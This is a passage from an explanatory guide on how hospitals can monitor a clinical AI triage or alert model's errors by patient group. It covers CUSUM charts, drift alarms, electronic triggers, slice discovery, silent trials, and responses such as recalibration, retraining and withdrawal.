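The first amount is positive because errors are more likely if the rate has doubled, and the second is negative because correct answers are less likely. At an error rate of 10%, the total falls by an average of 0.04 per patient and so stays near zero. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.04 per patient. The hospital chooses a line in advance and investigates when the total reaches it. With the line at 4, six errors in a row would trigger an investigation, as would eight errors in 21 patients if the total stayed above zero throughout.

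The chart will sometimes reach the line by chance, and the number of false alarms grows with the number of strata. The table gives approximate averages for 20 strata with 1,400 visits a year each.

| | Line at 4 | Line at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients between false alarms in one stratum | 1,700 | 38,000 |
| False alarms a year across all 20 strata | 16 | 0.7 |
| Patients needed to detect a doubling | 70 | 140 |

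Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 7 doubles the time to detection but cuts false alarms by more than 95%, which is usually worth the delay. It takes about five weeks for 140 patients to arrive in a stratum with 1,400 visits a year, and about five months in one with 340. The hospital must also wait for their labels.

A chart designed to detect a doubling is poor at detecting smaller changes. At error rates below about 14.5%, the total still drifts down on average, so a rise from 10% to 13% could go unnoticed for a long time. The chart is also sensitive to mistakes about the usual rate. If that rate is really 12%, a line at 4 will produce a false alarm about every 600 patients instead of every 1,700.

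In tests on synthetic data, Roy and colleagues found that a CUSUM chart's false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which randomly generated group of patients they tested it on than on the disease. An alarm threshold tuned on one group did not work reliably on another. Each hospital should therefore set the threshold using its own records, ideally from several periods.

Surgeons have used a risk-adjusted version of these charts that allows for how ill each patient was, which would help if a stratum's case mix changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge, but they report no trial of this.

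### Compare drift alarms with measured errors

An input-drift alarm compares recent patients' records with older ones and fires when they differ. It needs no labels, so it can react within days. But either the inputs or the error rate can change without the other, so Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should test for the two separately.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital system in Ontario. Their drift alarm detected the first wave after a delay, but the AUROC of a model that read the X-rays barely changed. The alarm correctly detected a change in the patients, but taking it as proof that the model was failing would have been wrong, at least on average. Scores for individual diseases were more sensitive to simulated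 changes than the overall figures.

The alarm's sensitivity varied a lot between groups, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached about 30%. It also needed large samples. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with samples of 4,000 images, but never with samples of 500. An emergency department with 28,000 visits a year sees 4,000 patients in about seven weeks, but would take almost three years to see 4,000 from a group that makes up 5% of visits.

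Subasri and colleagues compared drift alarms with model performance in different patient groups. Switching to a more sensitive troponin test caused no detectable drift at two of the Toronto hospitals. At a third, a change in the number of BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, set off the alarm. Around that change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 in patients with respiratory disease and by 0.26 in those with nervous system diseases. A drift alarm can therefore be a useful prompt to check errors by group, including groups with no obvious connection to the cause.

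Drift alarms detect change, so they don't detect a problem that was there from the start. If a model has always missed heart attacks in patients with nausea, this year's records will look like last year's and won't trigger an alarm.

### Use early signs of trouble

Some events suggest within days that a patient's first assessment was wrong, such as a return visit within 72 hours that leads to admission, or a move to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival. Hospitals can count these events in each stratum long before final diagnoses are available.

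Most of the events that electronic triggers flag are not errors. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* searched the 2019 records of five departments for three events: a return within 10 days that led to admission, an escalation of care within 24 hours, and a death within 24 hours.

| | Records |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 2,937 |
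| Ruled out after a quick look | 2,786 |
| Reviewed in detail | 151 |
| Missed opportunity to improve the diagnosis | 76 |

The search flagged about 39 records for every missed opportunity it found. Returns had the highest yield, at 3.0%, compared with 1.9% for escalations, and none of the 112 deaths involved a missed opportunity. The quick first look made the work manageable but may have discarded some real errors.

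*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* suggests reducing the workload further by using a language model to extract the final diagnosis from the notes, then a SPADE filter to discard cases in which the earlier symptoms had no plausible link to it. But if the filter's list links heart attacks only to chest pain, it will discard the atypical presentations the hospital is looking for.

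Return visits are a fair way to compare groups only if patients in each group are equally likely to come back to the same hospital. Even then, tracking return visits misses most errors, as the Spanish data showed.

Data on clinicians' overrides are available even sooner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists clusters of overrides, along with incident and near-miss reports, among the signals senior clinicians and safety teams should examine. If nurses raise the tool's recommended triage level for 4% of patients overall but 15% of those on immunosuppressants, they may have noticed something the model can't detect. A low override rate is not reassuring in itself, because nurses may miss the same patients the tool does or trust the tool too much.

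### Search for groups nobody thought of

The hospital's list of strata may leave out the group in which errors cluster. Automated slice discovery searches for combinations of patient characteristics for which errors are unusually common. In a simple version, the hospital trains a small decision tree on visits with known outcomes to predict whether the model was wrong. Each branch of the tree describes a group, such as patients over 70 who arrived by ambulance and take a beta-blocker. More complex versions group patients by the model's internal representation of them, then look for groups with many errors.

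The hospital must check any cluster it finds on new patients. Suppose the error rate is 5% overall and the worst branch contains 12 errors in 40 visits. If the AI makes 3 or 4 errors on the next 60 patients who fit the branch's description, the original finding was probably a fluke. If it makes 15, the hospital should add the group to its strata.

Slice discovery can't find errors that nobody has labeled as errors, or groups defined by something missing from the data it searches. A search may also fail without any sign. Roy and colleagues tested a related tool that tries to identify what causes a gap between groups. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong columns to examine, it found none of the 48 problems the model had caused, and nothing in its output indicated a fault.

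### Run the model silently or withhold some alerts

In a silent run, the model scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores. This avoids the distortion that arises when staff act on an alert and prevent the predicted outcome. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system that ran 12 models this way in Stanford Health Care's live electronic records. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's sepsis model silently at nine hospitals.

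A silent trial is the best time to measure errors by stratum, because the model can't yet influence the labels. Some outcomes will still be missing, because doctors treat patients in the usual way. The trial also can't show how clinicians will respond to the model, and it becomes harder to justify the longer it runs. If the scores identify patients with sepsis whom staff are missing, the hospital has to decide when to start showing staff the scores.

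Once the model is in use, the hospital could withhold a random share of its alerts, such as one in ten. In the earlier example, the model issued alerts for 80 of the 100 typical patients who would deteriorate without treatment and for 60 of the 100 atypical ones, but treatment hid the difference.

| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations after a withheld alert | 8 | 6 |
| Estimated total, at ten patients each | 80 | 60 |
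| Deteriorations without any alert | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

This recovers the correct figures, but about eight people would suffer avoidable harm. Prompt treatment would have prevented about six of the eight deteriorations in typical patients and two of the six in atypical patients. With counts this small, the estimates would also be very imprecise, and a larger experiment would harm more people.

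Withholding alerts is defensible only while there is real doubt about whether they help. Even then, the hospital should get approval from an ethics committee, keep alerts on for patients with the highest scores, and decide beforehand when to stop. Emergency patients often cannot consent. If the hospital mainly wants to find missed cases, randomly testing extra patients with low scores is easier to defend, because it adds care instead of removing it.

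### Respond to an alarm

The hospital should decide how it will respond to each alarm before it starts monitoring. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The framework covers whether the software is accurate, whether it is running properly and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and effort are a problem for health systems with few resources.

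It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* quotes a participant whose model worked well in one group of patients but failed in others. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most AI systems in use in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. No emergency department seems to have published results from tracking a model's errors by patient complexity and presentation over time, so most of the evidence for this kind of program concerns its separate parts.

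The first step after an alarm is to find out whether it is real and what caused it, because a new laboratory machine, a change in how nurses record symptoms, and a sicker group of patients call for different solutions. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with suspension if patients are at risk, and considers retraining only once the cause is known.

**Changing the threshold** is the quickest repair. If the scores are well calibrated, an alert is worthwhile when the risk exceeds:

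harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospitals may have to adjust the threshold when these harms change, and adjust the scores when the disease becomes more or less common.

A hospital can also recalibrate the scores for one group or alert at a lower score for that group. Either change could help the patients on fever-suppressing drugs in the earlier example, who got a score of 10% when their risk was 40%. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, while recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in 19. Neither change would help much with the three heart attacks among 100 women with the same triage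 record, because the hospital would have to flag all 100 women to catch them.

**Narrowing the model's use** means no longer showing its scores for the affected group. This works well if the group is easy to recognize on arrival, such as newborns or transplant recipients. Clinicians must know that the model has not assessed these patients.

Retraining takes longer and can cause new errors. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with simple recalibration and moving to partial or full retraining only if that isn't enough. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains that a model goes out of date if it is updated too rarely but can lose what it had learned if it is updated too often.

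Subasri and colleagues saw this in their data. Training for longer on recent patients made the model forget earlier patterns, and adding more records from community hospitals made it worse at academic ones. Updating the model whenever the drift alarm fired worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not at all. However, their deployment was simulated, and the AUROC gain of 0.44 they report during the pandemic is implausibly large, because it would mean that the model without updates had an AUROC of 0.56 at most.

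The hospital should test a retrained model against the old one on cases that were not used to develop either model, and report errors by stratum. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that such a test set loses its independence once its results guide further changes. They also recommend deciding in advance what would make the hospital return to the previous version.

A hospital may use one language model for several tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarizing or reasoning, so that a fault found in one use prompts checks in the others. If a model omits atypical diagnoses when summarizing charts, the hospital should check whether it also omits them when suggesting a differential diagnosis.

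**Withdrawal** is the right response if the model does more harm than good and no quick repair works. For example, the University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. A hospital can also withdraw a model too soon. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, notes that understanding why a model's performance declined can prevent this.

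Turning a model off also removes whatever protection it gave, so the hospital needs to know that staff can manage without it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends that professionals regularly practice high-impact tasks without AI. Triage nurses could work some shifts without the tool, which would also show the hospital how often nurses alone recognize the patients the tool misses.
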